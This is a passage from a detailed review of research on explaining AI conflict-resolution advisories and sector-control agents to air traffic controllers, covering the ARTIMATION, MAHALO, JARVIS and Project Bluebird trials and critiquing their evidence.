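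The 2022 report nevertheless concludes, on very weak evidence, that more explanation increased trust and awareness. Average confidence rose from 2.89 to 3.22, which is a total of three points across nine people. Average awareness rose from 3.00 to 3.22, a total of two points, so there would have been no rise if two controllers had each given a rating one point lower. The later analysis of the full group found no significant difference in trust between the displays.

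### Preferences and brain activity

In the debriefings, all 11 experts said they preferred the bare solution, though one also liked the idea of the heat map. The figure in the 2022 report was eight out of nine, so the later result may be unanimous only because of how the researchers classified one person with mixed feelings.

The students were more divided. By Hurter and colleagues' own count, six of the ten chose the bare solution, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Students were clearly more open to the heat map than experts were, but these counts do not support the paper's statement that students generally favoured it.

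The brain measure partly contradicted the questionnaires. The researchers compared alpha activity, a type of brain rhythm, over the right and left sides of the front of the head. They used the difference as an index of whether a person felt drawn to what was on the screen or inclined to withdraw from it. Students scored highest with the heat map, and experts scored highest with the storyboard, which they had rated poorly.

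None of these differences was statistically significant. The p-values were 0.1 for the students' preference for the heat map over the bare solution, 0.07 for their preference for it over the storyboard, and 0.088 for the experts' preference for the storyboard over the bare solution. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index captured the experts' immediate reaction, before their habits and thoughts about real work influenced them. That is possible, but a new and colourful picture might briefly attract anyone. Even if the experts did like the storyboard at first sight, their considered view of whether they could use it in a busy sector seems a better guide to what the screen should show.

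Familiarity may still have influenced that view, because the bare solution resembled tools the experts already knew. The researchers doubt that brief training in a trial can correct this bias. The students had fewer habits to overcome, but they also had less experience of how little time controllers have in a busy sector. Their openness to richer displays could mean that the next generation of controllers will want them, or only that the students have not yet had to work without time to read them.

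### Why the experts wanted less

The experts' main reason was time. One told Hurter and colleagues that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool". The bare solution let them decide sooner. With the other displays, they would have to study the information and check the proposal against it, which they expected to increase their workload and distract them from the rest of the sector. They feared that the storyboard in particular could cause cognitive tunnelling, in which a person concentrates so hard on one problem that they miss others.

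The controllers also complained that the heat map's coloured areas covered parts of the radar picture and made it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. Red was a poor choice because controllers take it as a call for immediate action. They thought the storyboard was so large that it would need a second screen, which the TAPAS controllers had disliked. A better design could remove some of these problems, and the researchers accept that their displays were dense.

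Before they looked at the explanation, experts tended to form their own solution and compare the tool's proposal with it. Most participants thought the proposals were good, but they hesitated when a proposal differed from their own. Students were more likely to doubt themselves, while experts usually assumed that their own solution was better. One controller was reluctant to accept somebody else's solution because, if it went wrong, he might be too far "out of the loop" to recover quickly.

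Some of the disagreement came from the algorithm's criteria. It tended to move few aircraft, whereas experienced controllers sometimes prefer to move several a little, so that no single flight has to make the whole adjustment. The experts said they did not know which parameters the algorithm used. Controllers cannot learn this from a map of safe and unsafe paths, but trainers could explain in one sentence that the tool favors fewer instructions and shorter paths.

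Unlike the bare solution, the heat map left the choice open, so a controller could avoid turbulence or bad weather that the algorithm did not account for. The students who liked the heat map valued this freedom. One controller also found the coloured area easier to remember than a number of degrees. Such a display is useful for finding a solution, even when it explains one poorly.

Most participants saw little use for the proposals in conflicts between two aircraft, which they could solve themselves. They thought the solution alone, without an explanation, might help with three or more aircraft, and that they would be more willing to accept the tool's proposals under heavy workload. This is understandable but risky, because controllers are also least able to spot a bad proposal in those situations. Some experts also saw a risk that controllers who trusted the tool in daily use might stop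 checking its proposals.

The trial did not test these predictions. Participants handled one conflict at a time, after a short introduction to the displays, and had no other traffic to manage while they read. The surrounding aircraft were recorded, so a slow decision had no consequences. Participants also had to spend at least 30 seconds on each solution, so they could not save much time when it came without an explanation. The experts drew on years of experience when they said they would have no time for explanations at work, but the trial did not measure how long they needed or what they would have missed.

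Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when a controller has very little time to decide, and suggest visual aids that help the controller form a picture of the problem instead. The recommendation is plausible for displays as dense as these. A trial would need continuous traffic, limited time and some faulty proposals to show that a controller decides just as well without any explanation.

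### Explanation before and after the shift

The participants thought trust had to come from training, briefings and debriefings, and that the richer displays belonged there or in planning work, where misdirected attention does less harm. A trainee could use them to learn how the algorithm behaves and then switch to the simpler display for live traffic. Experts, who reported little confidence in the tool with any of the displays, wanted more training on how it worked before relying on it. Cocchioni and colleagues adopted this division in their guidelines, recommending transparency for tasks without tight time limits.

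Similarly, flow managers in TAPAS opened the detailed explanations less often once they knew the system. That was observed behaviour, whereas the ARTIMATION controllers were giving an opinion about training they had not received. Nobody in the ARTIMATION trial learned to use the tool with explanations and then worked without them, so the understanding gained in training might fade, or might not help when the tool proposed something unusual months later.

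The experts also thought of using the tool to teach conflict resolution itself. Trainees could compare their own solution with the algorithm's and discuss why the two differed. Two of the nine experts in the 2022 report warned against doing this too early, because students might copy the tool's way of working before they had developed their own. Such students would later supervise the tool poorly, since they would have no independent solution to compare with its proposals. The participants did not agree on which display would be best for training.

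For live work, many participants wanted the tools available on request. This would suit a controller who has time to question an odd proposal. But the controller must first notice that it is odd, and one under pressure may not ask.

### JARVIS: changing the solution instead of the explanation

A newer SESAR project, JARVIS, worked on controllers' hesitation over solutions unlike their own. ENAC's *JARVIS* (2025) describes one of the project's products, a digital assistant for controllers, as using historical data to mimic human reasoning. According to ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024), the team gathered its first training data between May and July 2024.

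ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space tested the assistant in March 2025. A tool called TESLA detected conflicts and worked out possible clearances, and a second component, CORA, ranked them in the order controllers were likely to prefer (ENAC, 2025). Over three days, en-route controllers with more than ten years' experience kept traffic apart under three conditions: with TESLA alone, with CORA ranking the options by rules based on expert judgement, and with CORA ranking them using AI trained on controllers' real decisions. Software simulated the pilots and neighbouring sectors, according to an earlier ENAC announcement (2025).

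This set-up was closer to real work than ARTIMATION's because the controllers managed moving traffic and gave clearances themselves. It also allowed learned preferences to be compared with simple rules. If the rules did equally well, a centre could use a ranking that anybody can read and explain, and would have little reason to add a model that is harder to check. The comparison with the first condition is less clear. According to the earlier announcement, controllers in that condition used TESLA only to detect conflicts. If so, any benefit from CORA could come from having advice at all.

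The project did not say in its public announcements which condition worked best. ENAC writes that the March session brought new insights into usability, reliability and trust, but does not describe them. It planned another session for May and promised results by the end of 2025. CORDIS's *Wyniki projektu*, the Polish version of the project's results page, links to a public validation report for the assistant, which should contain the figures. The announcements show that developers are trying to make proposals more familiar to controllers, but provide no evidence that this reduces the need for explanation.

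## The MAHALO trials: explanation compared with similarity to the controller's own solution

Like JARVIS, the earlier SESAR project MUFASA made a tool's proposals resemble the controller's own. Researchers replayed controllers' own past solutions to them as if a machine had produced them, and the controllers rejected about a quarter. The follow-on project, MAHALO, compared two ways of helping a controller with an advisory. Researchers could reveal more about the advisory or raise its conformance, which is how closely it matches the way the controller would have solved the conflict.

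### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the MUFASA experiment, in which sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. A few weeks later they saw the same conflicts again, with advisories they believed came from an automated aid. Half of the advisories were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were colleagues' different but workable solutions to the same conflict. The researchers disguised the repetition by rotating the traffic picture and renaming the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

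Controllers accepted 75 per cent of their own solutions and 57 per cent of their colleagues', and they responded to their own about a second sooner. Westin counts 64 rejections among 256 replays, while TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, lists 61. Sixteen controllers with eight replays each would make only 128, so each replay may have appeared twice.

The team then studied 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to find the cause of the rejections. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn considered whether controllers are inconsistent, whether they distrust machines, and whether the display had failed to make the advisories clear.

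The participants' own inconsistency is the most likely cause. Each participant solved the same right-angle conflict four times. In at least three of the four attempts, seven of the 14 turned one aircraft so that it passed behind the other, and four turned one so that it passed in front. Only three turned one particular aircraft to the right as often. A replay of one past solution could therefore copy details that the controller did not care about and miss the controller's usual preference for passing behind or in front.

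The test of distrust failed because the five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, whether they were told the advisories came from a person or a machine. Some admitted accepting advisories they did not agree with. In the display test, the trainees compared two versions of a diagram. They found the reason for an advisory much easier to understand with the fuller version, but accepted advisories equally often with both.

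Controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions, which suggests that conformance has limits. Even a tool that copied their past behaviour perfectly would often surprise them, and they would still need some way to judge its proposals.

### How to read the heading-and-speed diagram

Both projects use the Solution Space Diagram, which researchers at Delft University of Technology developed. It appears as a ring around the selected aircraft. The direction of a point from the centre gives a heading, and its distance from the centre gives a speed. The inner and outer edges of the ring mark the aircraft's minimum and maximum speeds. Coloured areas mark combinations of heading and speed that would cause a loss of separation. A line from the centre shows the aircraft's current heading and speed, and if the line ends in a coloured area, there is a conflict.

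Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, show how to construct these areas. The construction starts with a circle of radius 5 NM around the other aircraft and two lines from the selected aircraft tangent to it. The two aircraft will lose separation if the selected aircraft's velocity relative to the other points between these lines. Shifting this wedge by the other aircraft's velocity converts it into actual headings and speeds, and cutting it off at the slowest and fastest speeds leaves the coloured area.

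In the invented conflict between A and B, the two aircraft start 85 NM apart. Seen from B, the wedge extends to either side of the direction of A by

arcsin(5 / 85) ≈ 3.4 degrees

After the shift, the coloured area at B's present speed of 450 knots runs from about 11 degrees left of B's course to 3 degrees right. On B's present course, the area covers speeds from about 373 to 473 knots. The controller can see at a glance that a left turn of 10 degrees is not quite enough, 20 degrees is ample, and a small speed change will not help. A right turn of 10 degrees would also work, but B would then pass in front of A.

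The diagram shows the alternatives to an advisory and which of them are safe, but not why the tool preferred one safe heading to another. Nunes and colleagues also point out that it leaves out altitude and covers only the first turn, so it does not show when B should return to its route, which the TAPAS controllers had wanted to know.

### Nine combinations of advisory and display

Westin, Borst and colleagues report the main MAHALO trials in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The trials took place in Italy and Sweden with 34 controllers. Two were excluded because of faulty data, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Most were highly experienced, with an average of 21 years in the Italian group and 17 in the Swedish group.

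Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six different ones six times each. Four to six weeks later they came back to supervise a program that handled routine traffic, detected conflicts and proposed a new heading for one aircraft. The advisories came from three sources:

- A personal advisory followed the controller's own pattern in the manual session.
- A group advisory came from a neural network trained on the solutions of all the controllers.
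- An optimised advisory came from an algorithm that ignored their preferences and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with as little deviation as possible.

The trials also used three displays. The simplest showed only a line for the proposed heading. The second added the heading-and-speed diagram, and the third also added text that explained the solution and gave the target distance between the aircraft at their closest point of approach. Every controller saw all nine combinations of the three advisory types and three displays in each of two conflicts, one with flight paths that met at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees.

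Controllers could execute an advisory unchanged, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advisory and instruct the other aircraft instead. The simulator then paused while controllers rated how far they agreed with the advisory, how well they understood it and how closely it resembled what they would have done.

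### What changed the controllers' responses

The amount of information had no significant effect on any measure in either country when results were averaged across the three kinds of advisory. The kind of advisory did matter, but the best kind varied from conflict to conflict.

| Conflict | Separation the optimised advisory aimed for | Agreement with the advisories | Average change controllers made to the proposed separation |
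|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 NM | Optimised above personal and group | Personal 1.62 NM, group 1.52 NM, optimised 0.54 NM |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 NM | No overall difference; depended on the display | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 NM | Personal and optimised above group | Personal 0.70 NM, group 1.45 NM, optimised 2.02 NM |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 NM | Personal and group above optimised | Largest for optimised |

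Acceptance followed a similar pattern. In the 68-degree conflict, Italian controllers generally accepted the optimised advisory unchanged and nudged the personal and group ones. Swedish controllers generally accepted the personal advisory unchanged and often nudged the optimised one. They also responded significantly faster to personal advisories than to group ones. In the other three conflicts, the type of advisory had no significant effect on response time.

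Westin and colleagues attribute much of the contradiction to the algorithm's different settings in the two countries. In Italy, the optimised advisory appeared early and proposed a small turn with a fairly tight separation. In Sweden, it came later than most controllers would have acted and left much more separation between aircraft.

In the Italian 134-degree conflict, as the display gave controllers more information, their agreement with group advisories rose and their agreement with personal and optimised ones fell (p = 0.011). The researchers tested for a combined effect of display and advisory type on four measures in each of four conflicts, and found it only here. If those 16 tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in six.

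Explanation also had little room to improve understanding. At least three-quarters of the Swedish controllers rated their understanding of a personal advisory at 5 or 6 out of 6 when it was shown only as a line on the screen. An experienced controller does not need a diagram to understand why an advisory would turn one of two converging aircraft.

It is also not known how much of the extra information the controllers read. According to MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed*, the researchers recorded eye movements in the Swedish trial, which could show whether controllers looked at the diagram and text before deciding. Westin and colleagues do not include eye movements among the seven measures they analyse.

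### When a display makes an advisory easier to refuse

Each controller's preferred separation explains some of the variation. Suppose a tool proposes turning B left by 19 degrees, which would leave 10.5 NM between the aircraft. The controller normally leaves about 7 NM, which would need a turn of only 14 degrees. With only a line on the screen, the turn looks reasonable and the controller may well accept it. Once text gives the 10.5 NM target, the controller can see that B would fly further out of its way than necessary, and reduces the turn.

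To look for this effect, the researchers split the controllers in each conflict into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advisory's target. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, when they had the text, the closer half typically left the separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by 2.57 NM and were less likely to accept the advisory as it stood (p = 0.014). In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, where the advisory aimed for 10.5 NM, both halves reduced the separation when they had the text, the closer half by about 1 NM and the other half by more than 3 NM.

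These differences show that preferences mattered, but they do not establish that the display brought them out. Westin and colleagues say that more information generally made the farther half less favourable, with the Swedish 134-degree conflict as an exception. The best sign of such an effect comes from the Italian 68-degree conflict. With the line alone, the farther half agreed with the advisory more than the closer half did (p = 0.031). With the text, the closer half agreed more, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.094).

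The groups are also small, with nine controllers in each Italian half and seven in each Swedish half. Seven measures, four conflicts and three displays allow 84 comparisons between the halves. Westin and colleagues list 11 significant differences, where chance alone would produce about four. This is suggestive, but they compared the halves separately within each display and did not test whether the gap grew as information was added.

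### Why acceptance is the wrong measure of an explanation

The researchers had expected controllers to respond more favourably when given more information. When the data showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction, they questioned that expectation. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* summarises their argument with a hypothetical tool that works badly. If the display shows how the tool reaches its proposals, controllers should accept fewer of them, and this lower acceptance would mean that the explanation had worked.

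Researchers cannot tell from a rise in acceptance whether an explanation is good unless they also know whether the proposals should have been accepted. A note that the tool's wind data are 20 minutes old would probably lower acceptance, but most controllers would still want it. Westin and colleagues add that the best solution to a conflict depends partly on the person who has to monitor it. They conclude that transparency should help controllers judge whether a solution suits the situation, and that controllers who understand a solution better may agree with it less.

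In the earlier MUFASA trials, controllers accepted 75 per cent of advisories in heavy traffic but only 57 per cent in light traffic, although the advisories came from the same sources. Westin suggests that controllers did not fully evaluate the proposals under time pressure, which would explain the higher acceptance in heavy traffic. In the Swedish follow-up, the trainees understood more with the fuller diagram but did not accept more advisories, and some of the experienced controllers accepted advisories against their own judgement.

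Westin notes that several earlier conflict tools failed because controllers would not use them, so acceptance is still a reasonable measure of whether a tool will stay in use in a control room. Judging an explanation, however, requires measuring appropriate reliance, which means accepting the tool's resolution when it is right and refusing it when it is wrong.

MAHALO could not measure whether a display helps controllers notice dangerous advisories. Westin and colleagues describe no advisory that would have failed to keep the aircraft apart, so a controller who reduced the separation from 10.5 NM to 7 NM was acting on preference. The trial offers some evidence that a display can help controllers notice a proposal they dislike. A dangerous proposal may be harder to notice, because the tool could display its target separation correctly even if it had left another aircraft out of its calculation.

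### Whether similarity can replace explanation

The MAHALO team nevertheless concluded in its guidelines that a personalised system does not need high transparency (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*). They write that "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required." They sort tools by whether they act as the controller would (conformance) and whether the controller understands why (transparency), and they see the greatest benefit in tools with high conformance and low transparency.

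The reasoning is plausible for routine conflicts. A controller who was about to turn B left needs no explanation when the tool proposes the same turn. The experts in ARTIMATION, who preferred the solution without an explanation, likewise hesitated when a proposal differed from their own. But "the right thing" here means what the controller would have done, which may be wrong.

The trial evidence is also weaker than the guideline suggests, partly because the personal advisories did not always closely reflect the individual controller's solutions. Six solutions to each conflict were too few to train a separate model for every controller, so the researchers built the personal advisories by hand from patterns in those solutions. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. In the Italian 68-degree conflict with the line alone, controllers even rated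 the personal advisory as less like their own solution than the optimised advisory (p = 0.005).

Controllers agreed most with the advisory they found most familiar, but their ratings cannot show whether similarity produced the agreement. They gave both ratings moments apart, after they had responded to the advisory, and someone who likes a proposal may come to believe they would have thought of it.

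The two repeated conflicts are a further difficulty. By the end, each controller had handled both of them 15 times, six by hand and nine with advisories. The repetition made sense because it kept differences between conflicts out of the comparison and the researchers had only three hours with each controller. But people need less explanation for a problem they have already solved many times. Controllers who had seen the text in one run might also have remembered the target separation when they later saw only the line. Both conflicts involved two aircraft at the same level, and ARTIMATION's participants saw little use for a tool's proposals in conflicts of that kind.

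Most importantly, the trial did not find the pattern that the claim implies. If conformance reduces the need for explanation, extra information should help with unfamiliar advisories and make little difference to familiar ones. In the only conflict where the display and the kind of advisory interacted, extra information lowered agreement with both the personal and the optimised advisories. The information may have exposed flaws in the personal models, but this result doesn't show that controllers can do without explanation when a tool's solutions resemble their own.

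Westin, Borst and Hilburn concede that a tool that matches the controller's own solutions will sometimes reproduce human errors, and that conformance does not measure the quality of a decision. Suppose a controller overlooks a third aircraft in one conflict out of 100. If a tool made the same mistake as often, but independently, both would miss the aircraft in about one conflict out of 10,000. If the tool copied the controller perfectly, both would miss it in one out of 100, and the tool's agreement would make the controller more confident. A separate check of each proposal against all nearby traffic would catch many such errors, but not those that depend on facts missing from the tool's data.

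Familiarity can therefore lead controllers to accept and trust a personalised tool regardless of how well it performs, which Westin raises as an ethical concern. Westin and colleagues suggest introducing automation with high conformance and reducing it as controllers come to trust the tool, so that they gradually learn better solutions. This might make a new tool easier to introduce, but its proposals would become less familiar just as controllers had grown used to accepting them, and explanations would then matter more.

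Personalisation may also narrow the range of solutions controllers use. Every MAHALO advisory turned one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both a little. CORDIS warns that such a tool could push controllers towards one way of solving a conflict. It also warns that comparing the advisory with their own plan adds a task they do not have today.

Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that a tool look for the best solution, adapt to the controller's preferences where feasible and appropriate, and explain any departure from them, rather than only mimic the controller. Separation distance seems the most promising preference to build in. For urgent conflicts, they consider it enough to show the resulting separation, which in the example of B would be a single number.

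Westin and colleagues want future tools to explain why a proposed solution is better than the controller's own when the two differ. For instance, if a controller wanted to turn B left by 14 degrees, the tool could explain that this would keep B 7 NM from A but bring it too close to another flight. MAHALO's text explained the tool's solution without comparing it with the controller's, so the trial did not test the kind of explanation that its own guidelines describe as most valuable.

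## Project Bluebird: agents that control a whole sector

Project Bluebird is a British research partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which provides en-route air traffic control in the UK. It is developing programs, which it calls agents, that each control all the aircraft in a sector at once. By contrast, each agent in TAPAS handled one flight, and each MAHALO advisory concerned a single conflict between two aircraft.

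The agents have so far controlled only simulated traffic. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's digital twin, a virtual copy of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights. It can vary how aircraft climb and descend, because controllers usually don't know an aircraft's weight or how quickly its pilot will respond.

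In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) expect controllers to work with such agents in one of two ways. The agent could control the sector while the controller supervises and intervenes, much as at level 3 in TAPAS. Or the controller could stay in control and accept or reject the agent's recommendations. NATS intends to keep humans in the loop for the foreseeable future, according to Procter's Stuff article, *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026).

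### How Hawk, Falcon and Mallard plan

Hawk follows rules that the researchers drew up from training materials and talks with controllers and instructors. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of rules. One keeps aircraft apart, and the other shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising levels sooner. Hawk works out one clearance at a time. In the invented conflict between A and B, it might turn B left and work out how to return B to its route only after B has passed behind A.

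Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of waypoints and levels. It uses an evolutionary search, related to ARTIMATION's genetic algorithm, to find efficient paths that keep the aircraft apart and take each one to its agreed exit. Suppose aircraft A enters the sector and its most efficient path conflicts with aircraft B's. Falcon then identifies aircraft that restrict B, such as an aircraft C that will cross beneath B at 34,000 feet. It plans all three paths together, and might move C down to 33,000 feet so that B can descend below A.

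Mallard is for future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, GPS-guided routes. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) give each route a parallel lane 3.5 NM to either side, so the two outer lanes are 7 NM apart. Aircraft stay within 1 NM of their lane, so those in opposite outer lanes are at least 5 NM apart.

Every few seconds, Mallard simulates every aircraft's plan up to an hour ahead. It tests the plans against different winds, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact. If two aircraft would come too close, it classifies the conflict by their headings, relative speeds, and climbs or descents, and consults a ranked list of strategies for that type. It inserts the first strategy into the two aircraft's plans, leaves the rest of each plan unchanged and simulates the whole sector again to check whether the change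 has caused another conflict. If a strategy does not lead to a safe plan within three successive changes, Mallard goes back and tries the next one. If no strategy works, it sends the two aircraft to empty flight levels and alerts the controller.

This search leaves a record of each conflict's type, the strategy chosen and the resulting change of plan. For A and B, the record might contain a crossing conflict at the same level, a descent for B and no other change. Because Mallard tries strategies in a fixed order, a controller can also infer that any strategy higher on the list was either unavailable or did not lead to a safe plan. The neural network in TAPAS provided no comparable record.

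Mallard is also the least tested of the three. Kent and colleagues have built its main components and tried them on a few simple training scenarios. Controllers who went through examples with the researchers found its logic broadly familiar.

### Grading the agents like trainees

To assess how well the agents controlled traffic, Carvell and colleagues adapted the basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers. The agents could practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Each agent then controlled traffic in three half-hour test exercises that the project had held back. Instructors watched and graded each run on a four-point scale, and a separate assessor read their reports and gave an overall verdict on each competency. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, which the human course also grades.

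| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling: effective instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination: meeting agreed exit conditions | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

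Neither agent passed, because a pass requires a satisfactory verdict in every competency. Hawk improved a great deal in seven months because the developers learned what to fix from the instructors' written reports. After it missed agreed exit levels and made only short-term plans in January, the developers changed its rules so that it would identify conflicts earlier.

The grades seem reasonably reliable. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some controlled by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above chance but well short of perfect. They agreed as much about the agents as about the trainees.

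Falcon had no losses of separation, but the safety verdicts apply a stricter standard. NATS teaches trainees to ensure separation, which means giving clearances that remain safe even if the controller can give no further instructions. Suppose B is at 33,000 feet and has to climb to 37,000, through A's level at 35,000. The tool predicts that B will pass through that level 8 NM from A. A clearance straight to 37,000 feet is safe only if B climbs as predicted. A controller can ensure separation by first clearing B to 34,000 feet, where it will level off below A even if the radio fails, and allowing the rest of the climb once A has passed.

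Under this standard, an explanation needs to show the controller what would happen if B climbed slowly or the next instruction never arrived, because B's path and the predicted 8 NM alone would make the direct climb look fine. Mallard already simulates both situations, so it could supply this information.

### Relevant aircraft and displayed plans

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, studied what a display should show about Hawk and Falcon. After discussions with controllers, they chose to show the agent's plan and the relevant aircraft, meaning the traffic that restricts what the agent can do with a selected flight. Falcon's display drew the plan as lines across the radar picture and marked the relevant aircraft with coloured circles. Hawk has no plan beyond its next clearance, so controllers had to infer its intentions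 from a list of the clearances it had given. Falcon's display included the same kind of list.

Both choices follow the way controllers already think about traffic. A controller about to turn B first considers which other aircraft matter, and then what to do about them. The circles and lines let a controller compare the agent's answers with their own without knowing anything about evolutionary search. Procter and colleagues say that relevant aircraft show how the agent decides and plans show why. The labels could easily be swapped, because a circle around A gives a reason for turning B, while the plan shows what will happen next.

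Controllers also need to learn where a tool is weak, as they already do with their existing tools. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two British operations rooms and spoke to 12 controllers. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that controllers had to get good at weeding these out. Controllers share such lessons with colleagues on their shift and check doubtful results against their other tools. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an imperfect AI tool could be useful, provided controllers can recognise when not to rely on it.

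This is harder with an agent still under development, because its weaknesses change. A controller who had learned in January 2025 to watch Hawk's exit levels would have been watching for the wrong thing by August. A display of relevant aircraft could help controllers notice such changes sooner than they would from experience alone.

### What controllers concluded from watching

Controllers watched Hawk and Falcon control a simulated sector and commented aloud on the agents' decisions. In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers disagreed, because the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots. At that rate, a 10 NM gap takes 25 minutes to shrink to the 5 NM minimum. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another.

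The controllers could diagnose this because they could see which aircraft had influenced Hawk. The clearances alone would have shown them only an unnecessary instruction, and they might have blamed something else. A controller who knows that Hawk overreacts to slow catch-ups can also discount similar decisions later.

The display was less helpful when Hawk failed to do something. Hawk kept one flight on an assigned heading when a competent controller would have let the flight resume its own route. The controllers could not work out why, because explanations were attached to clearances and Hawk had not issued one.

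Falcon gave the controllers more information than Hawk, but they found its plans harder to interpret. They liked having a complete plan for each aircraft. However, one remarked that Hawk showed immediately what was relevant, while Falcon also showed what it intended to do with all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret". Hawk's simpler output gives controllers less warning of what comes next. Procter and colleagues conclude that a more complex agent needs a display designed for its complexity.

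Hawk's simple rules can also mislead, because they can produce behaviour that looks like a longer plan. In August 2025 the assessor wrote that "forward planning was taking place", because Hawk had moved aircraft early to make room for later climbs and descents. According to Procter and colleagues, Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance, so its next instruction may surprise a supervising controller who relies on the apparent plan.

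The display helped the controllers decide whether to trust an agent, and sometimes they decided not to. They often judged that the agents did not control traffic well. One said that when an agent repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft, "you become a lot more negative". This agrees with the MAHALO researchers' argument that a good explanation of a poor tool should reduce acceptance. However, Procter and colleagues did not measure trust before and after. The controller's negativity came from seeing the same fault repeatedly, and some of it might have developed without the display's circles or lines.

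The researchers call these findings preliminary. They do not say how many controllers took part or describe any comparison sessions without the extra information. The controllers were observers with no traffic to control and no pilots to answer, so they could give the agent their full attention and discuss a decision for as long as they liked. The sessions are good evidence that relevant aircraft and plans make sense to controllers, but not that a controller could use them while responsible for a busy sector.

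### What the explanation of a plan should include

Keane and colleagues set out what the project would have to prove before anyone relied on its digital twin. One requirement is that agents can explain their plans accurately enough for an expert to assess them. The paper presents this as a goal and does not claim that the project has met it.

The display should look like the one controllers use at work, with sector boundaries and the current and selected level of each flight. It should also show the planned path and the points at which the agent will give clearances. The twin can also put the plan into flight strips, the slips on which trainees record instructions and plans for each aircraft. Experts should check the choice of relevant aircraft separately for each agent, because "relevant" has a different meaning for each. For Hawk, it means any aircraft that could lose separation with the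 selected one. For Falcon, it also includes aircraft that matter only because they restrict another relevant aircraft.

The explanation should also cover the agent's goals (such as the agreed exit level), how it usually reasons and the trade-offs it makes. Keane and colleagues suggest adding counterfactuals, which describe the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. For B, the explanation could read, "The agent turned B left because of a conflict with A. If A were 1,000 feet higher, B would have stayed on course." A controller can check this short explanation against the radar picture, and it is closer to a plain reason than anything ARTIMATION or MAHALO displayed.

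Nobody watching live traffic could read every branch of an agent's decision tree, so the paper recommends matching the level of detail to the assessor and the time available. Kent and colleagues make a similar distinction in their design for Mallard. For training and review, a controller could replay each conflict step by step and see which strategy Mallard chose. At work, the screen would show only the planned paths, the clearances ready to issue, and any conflicts with suggested resolutions, with the reasoning available on request. The researchers have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet evaluated them with controllers.

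These requirements would be harder to meet with an agent that learns by trial and error, because it has no rules or ranked strategies to display. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study about another Bluebird agent, considers a hypothetical live trial in which the agent advises a controller. One option is to display the agent's prediction of its future score, so that a sudden drop would serve as a warning. But the score also rewards staying on route, so a drop need not mean that aircraft are in danger. Explanations also compete for attention with the monitoring they are meant to support, according to the case study.

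Keane and colleagues expect experts who assess an agent's planning to also judge whether its explanations are valid. Experts can judge whether a plan is sensible and whether the circled aircraft ought to matter, but finding out whether those aircraft influenced the agent's decision requires a separate test.

### When one plan depends on another

A controller using a conflict tool judges one advisory against traffic they are already managing, but with an agent like Falcon they have to follow plans that depend on each other. In the earlier example, Falcon takes C down to 33,000 feet, although C was not in conflict with any other aircraft. To make sense of the descent, the controller has to know that B needs C's level and that B needs it because of A. A circle around B would not be enough to explain this.

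Intervening also becomes harder. If the controller keeps C at 34,000 feet because its pilot has reported turbulence below, B can no longer descend safely. The flow managers in TAPAS had the same problem when they adopted only some of the proposed measures, but they had a day to resolve it. A supervising controller needs to see which other clearances depend on the one they want to stop, and neither the circles nor the lines show this directly. An agent could recalculate the remaining plans immediately, but the controller would then have to check the new plans.

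It would therefore help if plans changed as little as possible. Mallard replaces only the part of a plan that causes a conflict, so a controller who has understood the rest should not need to read it again. It also ties clearances to events instead of clock times. For example, aircraft B might resume its route when it has passed aircraft A, and this instruction still works if the wind delays both. These features look promising for a supervisor, but their value depends on how clearly the display shows what changed.

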